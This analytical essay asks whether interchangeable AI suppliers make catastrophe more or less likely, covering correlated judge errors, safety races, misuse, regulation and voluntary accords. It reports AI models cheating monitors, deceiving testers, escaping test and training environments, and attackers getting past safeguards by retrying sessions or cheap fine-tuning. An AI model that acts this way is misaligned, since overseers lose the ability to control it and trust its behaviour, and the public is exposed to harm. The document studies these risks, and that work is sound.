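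In a separate experiment, Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 models without an answer key. All nine judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67 per cent for one of Meta's Llama models. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51 per cent and the small Qwen model 41 per cent.

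#### Adding more judges

Studies from 2026 point the same way. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. To estimate how many independent opinions the panel was worth, Kohli used this formula, in which *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors:

independent votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

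The average correlation between the judges was 0.391, which made the nine of them equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to no more than 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single judge. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and an answer counted as right if most of 100 people had chosen it. Some of the errors may therefore be reasonable disagreements with the majority.

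Using a model from a different family to check another model's work helps less than we might hope. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity as well as from their text. With one way of reading that activity, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. But the proportion of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9 per cent compared with 9.8 per cent within a family. With another method, it was slightly higher across families, at 8.9 per cent compared with 8.4 per cent.

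The reason is that shared errors also depend on how often each model is wrong. If both models have an error rate of *p*, the chance that both are wrong is

*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If two models each get 10 per cent of questions wrong, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of questions both get wrong from 4.2 to 3.3 per cent. Halving both error rates while leaving the correlation at 0.36 would reduce that share to 2.0 per cent. A customer may therefore do better by picking the most accurate checker than by picking the one least like the model it is checking.

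A different kind of AI judge may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialised decision models made correlated errors when grading, although it tested only two decision models.

Rival checkers are still worth using. In the example with a correlation of 0.36, the second model exposes 58 per cent of the first one's errors. But none of these studies tested whether one model could catch another that was hiding something. The goals of having interchangeable suppliers and independent checks also conflict somewhat. If suppliers catch up by training their models on a leader's replies, their models may become good substitutes partly by copying the leader's mistakes, in which case switching to one wouldn't help much.

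### Thin margins and the race to release first

Competition also affects how much developers can afford to spend on safety. In the earlier example, two companies each sold 500 million batches of tokens a year and needed to charge $3 per batch to cover their costs. If one of them also spends $100 million a year on safety testing, it needs to charge $3.20. Customers who can't see what the extra $0.20 pays for will choose the $3 model. In a full price war, the price falls towards the $1 cost of running the model, and neither company earns anything to pay for testing.

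The delay caused by testing may cost a company more than the testing itself. Rivals overtake frontier models so quickly that six extra weeks of testing could cost far more in lost sales than in testers' salaries. High profits would make such delays easier to afford, but they don't guarantee that a company will spend the money on safety.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of the choice between safety and speed. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

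A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − *e* to each other team, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everybody. Teams don't mind who wins if *e* is 0, but a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the enmity is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.1. If the leader chooses complete safety, the follower can win by lowering its own safety to just under 0.9. That is worth almost 0.9 to the follower, compared with 0.5 if it lets the leader win, so it lowers its safety. The leader then has to lower its own safety to stay ahead, and this continues until the leader's safety reaches 0.2. To win at that point, the follower would have to go below 0.1, which would be worth less than 0.1 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.1, a 20 per cent chance of something worth 0.5, so the follower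 has no reason to go further, and the race ends with an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

| Leader's advantage | Chance of disaster if enmity is 0.5 | Chance of disaster if enmity is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 0% |

Rivals with nearly equal capabilities skimp more on safety because a small cut is enough to change who wins. Adding teams makes this worse, since the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities vary at random between 0 and 1 and the enmity is 0.5, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives an average disaster risk of 42 per cent with two teams and 67 per cent with five. Suppliers of a commodity are numerous and nearly equal, so in this respect a commodity market is more dangerous than one with a few unequal suppliers.

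But the enmity column matters just as much. In the model, being first is a huge prize. In a true commodity market it wouldn't be, because the company that came second could sell an equivalent product a few months later. If becoming a commodity halves both the lead and the enmity, the risk stays the same.

Anthropic's huge spending commitments suggest that developers don't act as if they could comfortably come second. Hostility between them could also grow while the models on sale still look alike, if developers come to believe the first company to automate its research will gain a lasting advantage.

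### What could protect spending on safety

In the race model, every precaution slows a team down, but a commenter in LessWrong's *ai arms race* suggests that AI may need at least some kinds of safety to work in the real world. Training on human ratings, for example, became standard partly because it made models more useful. Companies will also pay more for an agent that respects restrictions than for one that might delete a database, so some safety work earns back its cost.

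However, customers pay for the safety they need now. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), Christiano said that fixing reward hacking and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. But he doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Research on that problem has hardly any customers today because nobody has a superintelligence to control yet.

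If courts hold AI developers liable for the harm their models cause, developers have a reason to look for faults that customers would never notice. But a company can't pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters a $1 billion accident better than a $10 trillion one. Insurance may not cover the rest. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that even the whole insurance industry might not have the capacity to cover the damage after a catastrophe.

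Under a shared standard, safety spending would not put one company at a price disadvantage. If both companies in the pricing example had to do the same $100 million of testing, both would need to charge an extra $0.20 per batch, and neither would lose customers to the other. If the standard were voluntary, each company could still gain by quietly doing less testing, which is the main argument for making it mandatory.

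Safety methods that are easy to adopt can also spread to everyone, as other advances in AI do. Hu and colleagues published a paper and code for a method that handles cheating that a monitor detects without penalising it. The method confines what a model learns from these cases to a separate set of parameters, which the developer deletes after training. In their experiments, this could also prevent cheating that the monitor had missed, while the model still learned the intended task. They tested only small models and simple monitors, but if the method works on larger models, any developer could use it with little effort beyond setting it up.

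Slowing down can't become cheap in the same way. Christiano argues that AI companies should pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. A company that paused alone would soon be selling an outdated model, and the more interchangeable its rivals' models were with its own, the faster its customers would leave.

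## Would commodity AI make a catastrophe less likely?

Even if every model did what its user intended, some users would intend harm, so the risk of catastrophe also depends on who has capable AI and how well everyone else can defend themselves. Commoditisation changes both, which makes some kinds of catastrophe more likely and others less likely.

### Misuse when another supplier will help

Suppose an attacker wants help breaking into a company's network, and every supplier's model refuses 95 per cent of such requests. With one supplier, a single request has a 5 per cent chance of success. With ten suppliers whose models are equally good and refuse independently of one another, the attacker can ask each model once, and the chance that at least one will help is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If one of the ten models is open-weight and somebody has removed its safeguards, the attacker is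 certain to get help, however careful the other nine suppliers are.

A company's refusals protect the public only while its model is clearly better than the alternatives. Kannegieter points out that commoditisation gives attackers more places to find a model without safeguards.

Attackers were already using such alternatives in 2026. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used software that security teams had developed to test their own defences. It lets an AI agent search a network for weaknesses and try to exploit them. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the attackers ran it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers provide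 access to models that the attackers couldn't easily use under their own names.

These attacks don't require the latest models. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference that many groups use older ones, such as DeepSeek's, because their safeguards are easy to overcome. If the model refuses, the attacker can start a new session and try again. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker named the target and asked for a way in. Ninety minutes later, the agent had found and exploited a weakness.

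The NCSC also found that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. That is only partly reassuring, because many organisations have neglected good practice for decades. The attacks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, although the agency warns that future tools may be stealthier (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency's findings are good evidence that cheap AI has made ordinary hacking faster and cheaper, but not that it has made a catastrophe possible. The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years (*Cyber chief*, 2026).

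### AI that obeys the wrong person

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that outperforms people at virtually any mental task. In *ASI existential risk*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that its main danger is the power it would give to whoever uses it, whether or not anyone loses control of it.

The argument starts from the fact that the same knowledge can help and harm. Quantum mechanics led to much of modern medicine and to nuclear weapons. An AI that understands viruses well enough to cure the diseases they cause will also understand how to make those viruses more harmful. Its developer can train it to refuse dangerous requests, but armed forces and some open-source groups will want a model with fewer limits, and removing safeguards is cheap. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more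 helpful for producing pandemic agents.

Few people want to cause mass death, but some have tried. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo set out to bring about the apocalypse. It recruited more than 10,000 people, some of them trained scientists, and police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million. Its attacks killed dozens. Nielsen worries that ASI would give such groups the competence they have lacked.

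How bad this would be depends on whether there is a "recipe for ruin", Nielsen's term for a cheap, easily made technology that could kill most of humanity. Nobody knows of one, but one candidate is a virus as contagious as measles and as lethal as Ebola. Another is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. The world might survive wide access to ASI if no such recipe exists, but if one does, commodity ASI would put it within reach of everyone who wanted to use it.

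Nielsen's argument is a direct objection to step 4 of the reassuring argument, which infers that catastrophe is unlikely because the models are easy to align. He suspects that alignment work increases the danger. For example, training on human ratings made ChatGPT more polite and helped it become a very successful product, which drew more money into the race to build stronger AI. Alignment is still useful, though, because a world with misaligned ASI would have the problem Nielsen describes as well as the misalignment.

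Nielsen also considers the reply that people in 5000 BCE would have expected disaster if they had known how much destructive power individuals would one day have, but that laws and institutions improved enough to prevent it. He accepts this but thinks it would be foolish to assume that they will improve fast enough again, because science and technology seem to be advancing much faster than governance.

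### When wide access helps defenders

Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, argue in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that restricting powerful AI to a few companies creates single points of failure. If public safety depends on nobody else having a dangerous model, one leak of its weights removes the protection, and people who relied on the restriction may not have prepared any other. Restriction also means that only researchers at those companies can study the best models in depth.

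They prefer to assume that attackers will get AI and to strengthen the likely targets. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords. But an email filter can detect suspicious patterns in the messages, and a browser can block a fake website. Defenders who have the same AI as attackers can also search their own systems for flaws and fix them before attackers find them.

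#### Software

This works best when one person's fix protects everyone. If AI finds a flaw in a popular program, the developer can repair it once and send the repair, called a patch, to every user at almost no cost. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the team behind Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month.

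But users still have to install the patch, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was. Suppose attackers need 30 days to turn a new patch into an attack, and a hospital needs 20 days to test and install it. If AI made both ten times faster, attackers would need 3 days and the hospital 2, so the hospital would still finish first. But suppose the hospital spends 10 of its 20 days waiting until it can shut down its systems. AI can reduce only the other 10 days to 1, so the hospital would take 11 days, and attackers would have 8 days to break in.

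Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker's agent gets immediate feedback on whether an attack has worked, so it can keep trying. A defender's agent often gets no clear sign of success, and a mistake could shut down the system it is protecting, so a person has to weigh each action. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates and that attacks had not yet risen to match. Two months later, the NCSC reported a marked rise.

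Defenders may also run short of skilled help. Some security companies are turning away customers because they can't keep up with the number of attacks, although others in the industry disagree that this is a problem (Kobie, 2026, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients*). Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at America's National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but clears the dry brush. If Joyce is right, Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about software in the long run even though attackers have an advantage now.

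#### Biology

The human immune system can't be patched like software. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence being published in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise it until December, after months of trials and manufacturing. Better AI could have shortened the design stage by only a few days. Giving everyone a model that can design vaccines would therefore do little to protect them from someone who used the same model to design a virus.

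Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences against biological weapons to be checks on people who try to buy dangerous materials or order DNA. They point out that information about such weapons is already online and that these checks work whether or not an attacker has used AI. The checks are therefore worth having in any case, but they don't get much stronger when more people have AI. They also have the same weakness as refusals by AI suppliers, because an attacker needs only one company that doesn't check its orders.

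### Agents that escape control

A commodity market would probably have more accidents with agents, but each might be easier to contain. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of copying itself to a computer that its operator doesn't control. With 1,000 agents, the chance of at least one escape in a year is about 1 per cent, and with a million we should expect about ten escapes. Many operators would also run open-weight models, so no supplier could monitor them or cut them off, and suppliers with thin profits might have spent less on safety.

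If AI were a commodity, however, banks and governments could use models as capable as an escaped agent to find it and block its access to money and chips. An escaped frontier model with no equals might outmatch every system people used to look for it. This protection would be weaker if the defenders' models shared the escaped model's blind spots, and it wouldn't help if the agent could do irreversible damage before anyone noticed.

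During security tests over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta went beyond their test environments and reached real-world systems, Martin reports. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe, but since four rival companies had the same problem, a customer couldn't count on avoiding it by switching suppliers.

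Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations will test AI on minor decisions before trusting it with major ones. They argue that a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would never get a more important job. This is a good argument about obvious faults, but a model that has learned to please whoever grades it would also do well in a trial. They accept that models can deceive their testers, and treat this as an engineering problem that AI can help to solve.

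Nielsen doubts that people will be so cautious. The Soviet Union, for example, built a system called Dead Hand to launch nuclear weapons automatically if an attack killed its leaders.

### A few people seizing power

Somebody who wants to take over a country normally needs thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they may refuse. A small group whose AI could do those jobs would need far fewer people to agree. If only that group had such AI, others might be unable to resist.

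Commoditisation offers the most protection against this danger. The group's opponents could buy equally good AI to defend their networks, investigate the group's plans and organise resistance. This is one reason Narayanan and Kapoor want powerful AI to be widely available. Nielsen fears what individuals could do with ASI, but he also warns against concentrating power in AI companies and would rather build up defences and institutions outside them.

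People with equally capable models can still have unequal power. A government with enough chips to run ten million agents has a large advantage over an opposition party that can afford ten thousand. It can also use cheap AI to monitor its citizens or replace officials who might disobey. Interchangeable suppliers are therefore better protection against a takeover by one AI company than against a government that already controls the police and most of the chips.

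### Losing influence slowly

People could also lose control of their future without an attack or a rebellious AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both depend on human work. A government that needs its citizens to pay taxes and serve in the army has to keep them reasonably content. If AI can do the work and generate the tax revenue, the government has less reason to care what citizens want.

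The process would advance through many sensible decisions. A company replaces its staff with AI because its rivals have done so and can charge less. The staff lose income, so they have less influence over what other companies produce. The firms that own the most AI become richer and gain more influence over legislation, while AI-generated news and entertainment shape what voters believe. Each loss of influence makes the next one easier. Aligning every model with its owner wouldn't be enough to stop this, because the models would already be doing what their owners asked, even though no owner had asked for the overall result.

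Commodity prices would make this happen faster. If a single supplier charged high prices, many jobs might stay with people because the AI would cost more than their wages. A competitive market would remove that protection, and employers who wanted to keep their staff would find it harder to survive. Cheap AI would also lower the price of many goods, but people who had lost their wages would need another income to buy them.

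In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society moving towards disaster with hardly any opposition. The feedback loops in their account all make matters worse, but real people react to what they think is coming. They form movements, demand new laws and sometimes fight, and these reactions could slow the process, reverse it or change its direction.

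This makes a smooth, unnoticed decline much less plausible. But the objection is strongest while people still have bargaining power. A strike by dock workers can stop a country's trade today, but it would achieve little in a port that AI could run without them. Resistance is more likely to succeed if it begins before employers and governments can manage without people, and cheap AI shortens the time available. Narayanan and Kapoor take a middle position. They think gradual damage from people and companies using AI for their own ends is extremely serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

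### Many systems failing together

A slow decline could also end in a sudden failure. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes small disruptions that gradually weaken society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. AI could make this more likely if banks, hospitals and power companies all came to depend on it.

Interchangeable suppliers can back each other up if they have enough spare capacity. Suppose five suppliers each serve a fifth of the market and use 90 per cent of their chips. If one fails, the other four can take on only about 44 per cent of its work. When chips are scarce, one company's failure would therefore affect everyone, even if customers could switch suppliers in seconds.

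Backups also help only if they don't fail for the same reason. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that when many applications use the same model, an attacker can exploit one flaw in all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They attribute this risk to restrictions on who can develop AI, which leave fewer models to choose from. But a commodity market can produce the same result. If twenty companies host the same open-weight model, customers can switch hosts after a fire in a data centre, but a flaw in the weights would affect all twenty. Using different models would be safer, but because they share many errors, each added model gives less protection than a fully independent one would.

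Organisations can also fail together by making the same change at the same time. Johnson reports that American policymakers are concerned about outages that seem to result partly from widespread patching of flaws that AI found. The patches may still be worth installing, but a defence that spreads quickly can cause trouble in many places at once.

### Three possible markets

Whether commodity AI is safe depends on how capable the commodity models are and whether anyone has much better ones. In a weak commodity market, many suppliers sell interchangeable models that can't do much damage. In a strong commodity market, the models are also interchangeable, but any of them could help cause a catastrophe. In a market with a private frontier, many suppliers sell cheap older models while a few developers keep stronger ones for themselves.

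| Route to catastrophe | Weak commodity AI | Strong commodity AI | Cheap older models and a private frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | AI adds little to what attackers can do | Most dangerous, since one careless supplier is enough | Dangerous once cheap models catch up |
| Loss of control | Agents are easy to stop | More escapes, but defenders have equal models | Few outsiders can monitor or match the strongest agents |
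| Seizure of power | AI gives nobody a decisive advantage | Harder, because opponents have equal models | Easiest, because a few people have the best AI |
| Slow loss of influence | Employers and governments still need people | Fastest, because cheap agents can do most work | Starts with work that cheap agents can do |
| Systems failing together | People can take over | Severe if the models share flaws | Severe if many users depend on the same models |

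The conclusion that commodity AI would be safe follows only if the models being sold are weak. Some harm would remain, such as cheap fraud, but people could recover from it. This safety comes from the models' limits, so it would last only as long as those limits did. If the models were strong, competition among suppliers would make a takeover by a small group less likely but misuse much harder to prevent.

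The AI market in late 2026 most closely resembles the market with a private frontier. Open-weight models handle most of the traffic on OpenRouter, and the best of them are a few months behind the closed models on sale. Leading developers have stronger models that they haven't released, including some that solved famous mathematical problems. The match isn't perfect, because anyone can buy access to very capable closed models, and outsiders don't know how far ahead the unreleased ones are.

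There is a similar gap in hacking. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models solved the hardest hacking test AISI had built, a simulated network with no planted flaws, while many attackers were still using older models. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that progress at the frontier has changed the risk for all organisations, and KBY Technologies reports that the agency now wants them to install patches within hours.

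The gap gives defenders some time. Software makers can find and repair many flaws if developers let them use a new model before attackers have anything as good. A lead of several months is valuable for this if users install the patches. It is far less useful against a new biological virus, because several months is not long enough to test a vaccine and build the factories to make it.

The gap also leaves a few companies with AI that nobody else can match, so the public has to trust them not to misuse it or lose control of it. And the gap only postpones the misuse problem. If a private model can help someone start a pandemic, and open-weight models keep catching up at the current rate, anyone will be able to download a model with that ability within a year or so.

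## What would regulating AI as a public utility do for safety?

Altman calls intelligence a utility to describe how OpenAI will charge for it. In law, a utility is a business that the government puts under special rules because people depend on it and competition doesn't protect them well enough. Some people want those rules for AI partly on safety grounds. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025), for example, cites OpenAI's warning that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. But legislators designed utility law mainly for industries such as railways, telephones and electricity, where the usual complaints were high prices and unfair treatment.

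### What makes a business a utility

Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, explains that there has never been a mechanical test for what counts as a public utility. Lawmakers looked for overlapping similarities between businesses, and over the years they have treated blacksmiths, wharves, grain elevators and banks as utilities. These businesses usually provide an input that many other activities need, and they sell a service rather than a good that customers can trade. Competition in their markets is also limited, for example because one or a few firms can serve the whole market most cheaply or because customers find it too hard to switch.

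Public utility law aims to get infrastructure built and keep it reliable, to stop powerful suppliers from overcharging customers or favouring some over others, and to give everyone access. Regulators have used different tools in different industries. They can control entry by requiring a licence to start a business or build a major plant. They can impose a duty to serve, which makes a supplier accept every customer who is willing to pay. They can also set prices that cover the supplier's costs plus a reasonable profit, and require suppliers to treat similar customers equally.

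The AI industry has four layers (chips, cloud computing, models and applications), and some fit this description better than others. Chips come from very few companies, including Nvidia, which designs them, and TSMC, which manufactures them, but they are goods that people can resell. Cloud computing fits better. It is a service the other layers need, and Equitable Growth's *The AI Technology Stack* (2025) reports that three companies dominate it and that switching between them is difficult and costly. Applications fit worst, because there are thousands of them and many are easy to replace.

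Models are the disputed case. Ramzanali and Rajan (2026), in *AI Neutrality*, cite an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 88 per cent of what businesses spent on access to models in 2025. They argue that even if the leader keeps changing, the result may be a "serial monopoly", in which whichever company has just released the best model can exploit its customers for a few months. That is plausible for frontier models but not for last year's capabilities, which buyers can get from dozens of hosting companies.

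The usual case for utility regulation therefore assumes the opposite of the forecast that AI will become a commodity. If suppliers were interchangeable, customers could protect themselves by switching. But one of the law's aims that Sitaraman lists, preventing "destructive competition", would still apply. In the earlier example of two identical AI companies, the price war pushed the price below what either needed to pay for training. American regulators once controlled prices and entry for airlines and lorry companies partly to prevent such price wars, though Congress removed most of those controls around 1980.

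A financial crash could also change what is politically possible. *After the AI Crash*, a white paper summarised in the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, proposes utility-style regulation as one of several reforms for Congress to adopt if AI investment collapses. Electricity offers a precedent. After Samuel Insull's power empire failed in 1932, wiping out more than $2 billion of investors' money, the industry was restructured into regional monopolies, according to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*.

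### Serving everyone, including dangerous customers

A power company has a duty to serve its customers and doesn't ask what they plug in. If AI companies had the same duty, they might have to supply people they suspect of planning an attack. Ramzanali and Rajan would avoid this by banning only unreasonable discrimination between similar customers, and they accept that a supplier may refuse terrorists and criminal groups or slow down spammers. Banks are a better model than power companies here, because they must check who their customers are and report suspicious payments.

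The harder problem is telling a real safety reason from an excuse. Windsurf, a start-up that sold a coding agent, relied on models from Anthropic, which also sold a coding agent. After reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off the start-up's access, and Anthropic's executives said openly that they didn't want to help a competitor. Another company in that position could say it was preventing misuse, and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise.

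Besanson and Celani (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, propose an audit that might catch some of this. An auditor would send the same kinds of request through a developer's own app and a rival's app that runs on the same model, then compare the slowest responses and the rates of refused service. A gap of more than about 15 per cent over a week would count as a warning sign unless the developer had documented an objective reason. For example, if 99 per cent of requests finished within 2 seconds on the developer's app but within 2.4 seconds on the rival's, the developer would need to explain the 20 per cent gap. The audit can show that a developer treats customers differently, but someone with safety expertise would still have to judge the reason.

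Equal treatment is a bigger problem when a developer wants to hold a model back. Ramzanali and Rajan would apply their rule to the developer's own uses as well as its customers'. On a broad reading, a company could no longer keep its best model for its own research and sell others a weaker one. This would reduce the danger of a few people having AI that nobody can match, but it could also push a model onto the market before anyone knew how dangerous it was. The rule might even stop a developer from giving software makers early access so that they can fix flaws before attackers find them. A law could allow early access by treating defenders as a separate class of customer, but legislators would have to think of that in advance.

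### Who pays for safety

Price regulation could keep AI companies from winning customers by skipping safety testing. A regulator could require rivals to do the same testing and set prices that cover its cost. A company with a protected market would also lose less by delaying a release, so it should be less inclined to cut corners on safety.

The details of the price formula matter, though. Regulators traditionally calculate what a utility may collect from its customers roughly like this:

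allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + (rate of return × capital invested)

In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that letting a utility earn a set return on its capital can encourage it to invest too much. Suppose an AI company raises money at 7 per cent a year and the regulator allows it a return of 9 per cent. A $10 billion data centre then brings in $200 million a year more than it costs to finance. If the company spends $100 million on safety researchers, it recovers only the $100 million, because salaries are an operating cost and earn no return. The company therefore profits from buying more chips but not from hiring more safety staff, and more chips could mean more powerful models. A regulator could correct this by allowing no return on data centres it considers unnecessary, or by allowing a return on safety spending too.

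Regulation can also entrench the companies it covers. If every developer must pay for the same $100 million of tests, a company that sells 500 million batches of a million tokens has to add $0.20 to the price of each batch to cover the cost, while one that sells 5 million batches has to add $20. Few newcomers could survive that. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) warn that relying on a single supplier is dangerous. They imagine a pandemic in which only one company can deploy a model for diagnosing patients, and a flaw in that model leads doctors everywhere to give the wrong treatment. They use this example to argue for regulating concentrated markets, but it applies equally to regulation that makes a market more concentrated.

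### Licences and inspections

Control of entry may be the part of utility law most useful for safety. Many American states require a power company to get approval before it builds a large plant. A similar law could require an AI developer to show that it had adequate safeguards before it started a huge training run or released a model. For open-weight models, the check would have to come before release, because the developer can't recall the weights afterwards.

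Inspection is practical when there are few developers. METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic to assess how fast its research was going. At that pace, one team could visit four companies a year, so two teams could cover half a dozen frontier developers. Inspecting hundreds of developers in many countries would be far harder, and inspectors can't visit everyone who has downloaded a model.

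A licence also gives the government power over the developer, and governments don't always want more safeguards. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) reports that Anthropic refused under pressure to remove protections from its technology, and that the White House, despite its commitment to deregulation, took a regulatory approach to the company. A company that needed a licence to operate would find it harder to refuse. Any licensing law would therefore need to limit what officials can demand and let a court enforce those limits.

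### When voluntary rules stop working

In March 2025, Kannegieter argued that commoditisation would weaken AI companies' teams that try to prevent misuse. Their rules apply only to users of their own company's model, so those rules matter much less when a customer can get similar performance from a model hosted abroad. Voluntary standards also require producers to coordinate, which gets harder with each new producer. Kannegieter concluded that government action would become far more necessary, but accepted that some proposed laws would do more harm than good and that states would struggle to control foreign models.

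Coordination is more likely to fail as the number of companies grows. If each company has a 95 per cent chance of keeping a promise for a year, independently of the others, the chance that all of them keep it is about 74 per cent with six companies and about 13 per cent with forty. This matters most when one company breaking the promise is enough to defeat its purpose, as with a promise not to release a model that helps people make biological weapons.

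#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the most prominent voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have independent board members oversee the process.

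The accord originally had no dates. In December the White House published some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum company standards for the controls, and try to convene independent board members to check that the company is complying |

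The auditors have no deadline, and the commitments remain voluntary. Trump called them "morally binding" but announced no way to enforce them, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation, though one that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

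The accord covers the companies that sell the best closed models, so it is reasonably well suited to dangers that appear first at the frontier. It does much less about dangers that arise when other developers catch up. Moonshot AI makes the best open-weight model and Amazon makes the best American open-weight model, and neither company signed. If an auditor persuaded a signatory to withhold a dangerous capability, the public would be protected only until someone outside the accord developed it.

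#### Agreed limits on capability

OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026 goes further. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, call for developers to agree on limits to how far AI can exceed human ability. A developer could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They argue that without shared rules, cautious companies will fall behind. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a closed training environment, and that the company says this had "a real competitive cost".

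OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which is a score of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = *e* to the power of −(average of log *p*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the next token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Perplexity is precise and takes little compute to measure, but reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so two models with the same perplexity could pose very different risks.

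The proposal also doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Competition law might be another obstacle, because rivals who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. A government could deal with these problems by setting the limits itself, but only for companies under its jurisdiction.

If all the leading closed developers stopped at an agreed limit and the followers refused to join, the followers could reach that limit within months at the current lag. They might then slow down because they would have no stronger model to copy, but the agreement would not stop them from going further. An agreement among a few developers can provide some time for safety work. To last, it would need to include China, and Kannegieter thinks that is possible because Beijing and Washington both have reason to fear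 terrorists with unrestricted models.

### What would work with many equal suppliers

If models became a commodity, governments could still regulate the computing power that developers need to train them. Kannegieter expects commoditisation to shift profits from models towards applications and hardware, and the supply of advanced chips would probably remain concentrated. A law could require cloud companies to identify customers who rent enough chips for a frontier training run and to report what those customers are doing. Computing power is also the part of the AI industry that best fits the traditional case for utility regulation.

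Such controls would weaken over time. If chips keep improving at 49 per cent a year, a training run that costs $1 billion today will cost about $136 million in five years, even without better training methods. The controls would also do little to stop a single attacker with a downloaded model, who needs far fewer chips to run it than its developer needed to train it. They would be more useful against someone trying to run millions of agents.

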